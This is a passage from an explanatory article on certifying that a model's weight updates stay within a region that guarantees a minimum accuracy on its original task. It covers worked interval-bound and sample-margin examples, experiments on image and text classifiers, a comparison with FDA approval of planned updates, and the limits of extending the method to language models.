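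The researchers do this by finding a region of weights in which every model meets the limit. In the simplest version, each weight has its own permitted range:

1. Choose a range around the current value of each weight.
2. For each test example, calculate the worst output that any weights within the ranges could give.
3. Count the examples on which even the worst output is correct. Every model in the region gets at least that share of the test examples right.
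4. Widen the ranges as far as the required accuracy allows.
5. During later training, move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

Suppose a classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "yes" if the total is positive. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and both inputs equal to 1, the total is 1. If each weight can change by up to 0.3, the lowest possible total is 1.7 − 1.3 = 0.4, so the answer is "yes" for all weights in that range. If each can change by up to 0.6, the lowest total is 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2, and the method cannot certify the answer. In a deeper network, the method passes the range of possible outputs from each layer to the next.

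The guarantee can be too cautious, because different examples may have their worst outputs at different weights. Suppose a model's only weight is a cut-off, now at 0.5, and the model correctly places one item at 0.45 below it and another at 0.55 above it. If the cut-off can move between 0.4 and 0.6, the model can get either item wrong, but never both at once. The method checks each item separately, so it guarantees neither. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider, which can leave almost no room to change the early layers.

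The test examples are also only a sample. To allow for this, the researchers subtract a margin from the limit. For a score between 0 and 1, N independent examples and a probability β of being misled, the margin is

√[log(1/β)/(2N)].

With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10 per cent, the worst-case error on the sample must be no more than 6.1 per cent. The examples must not have been used to choose the region, because the region may then fit them better than it fits new examples. The method can also save several regions and choose between them later. If a developer certifies ten regions on the same 1,000 examples and wants all ten guarantees to hold at once, the margin rises to about 5.1 points.

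The probability β applies to the certificate as a whole rather than to each update. If the sample is representative enough, every later update that stays in the region meets the limit, but if the sample is misleading, every later update could fail. Making more updates therefore tests the certificate only if someone also checks the updated models on new examples from the original task.

### How far the guarantee reaches

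Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied the method to a small image classifier with two convolutional layers and one final layer. For ResNet18, a larger image network, they updated only the final classifier. For language tasks, they left the language models unchanged and trained a single layer on top to recognise hate speech or classify text as positive, neutral or negative. In these tests, the updated models could learn from new datasets or languages while keeping a guaranteed level of accuracy on the original task.

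The restriction can make learning much harder. In one experiment with handwritten digits, researchers certified the small classifier's performance on one pair of digits, then trained it on a second pair. When they chose the region only for its size, accuracy on the new pair was 20 per cent. When they used examples of the new digits to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy reached 73 per cent, but this result, which the guarantee does not cover, had a standard deviation of 18 points across 15 seeds.

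Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compare their method to the FDA's advance approval, which they say allows planned updates only if a company can show beforehand that the updates are safe. An FDA plan also includes a method for validating the changes, so some of the evidence can come from testing the retrained model. A certified region could reduce that testing, because the company would already have a guarantee for the original patients. The company would still have to test the retrained model on patients from the new hospitals.

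A certificate of this kind covers the next run only if training starts from the certified model and the weights stay in the region. Under those conditions, the company can change the data, the seed and the training algorithm. If it retrains from new random weights, the result will almost certainly fall outside the region. Moving the weights back inside would restore the guarantee but could destroy most of what the new run had learned. If the company changes the architecture, it needs a new certificate.

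For a language model, one would also have to express the desired behaviour as a score that the method can bound. This is straightforward for a classifier with three possible answers, but harder for a behaviour such as honestly reporting a failure, which depends on a long series of tokens that each pass through many layers. The bounds could become too loose to permit any useful update. The reference penalty that Feng and colleagues tested also keeps a model close to its starting point and works on a language model's whole answers, but it offers no guarantee.
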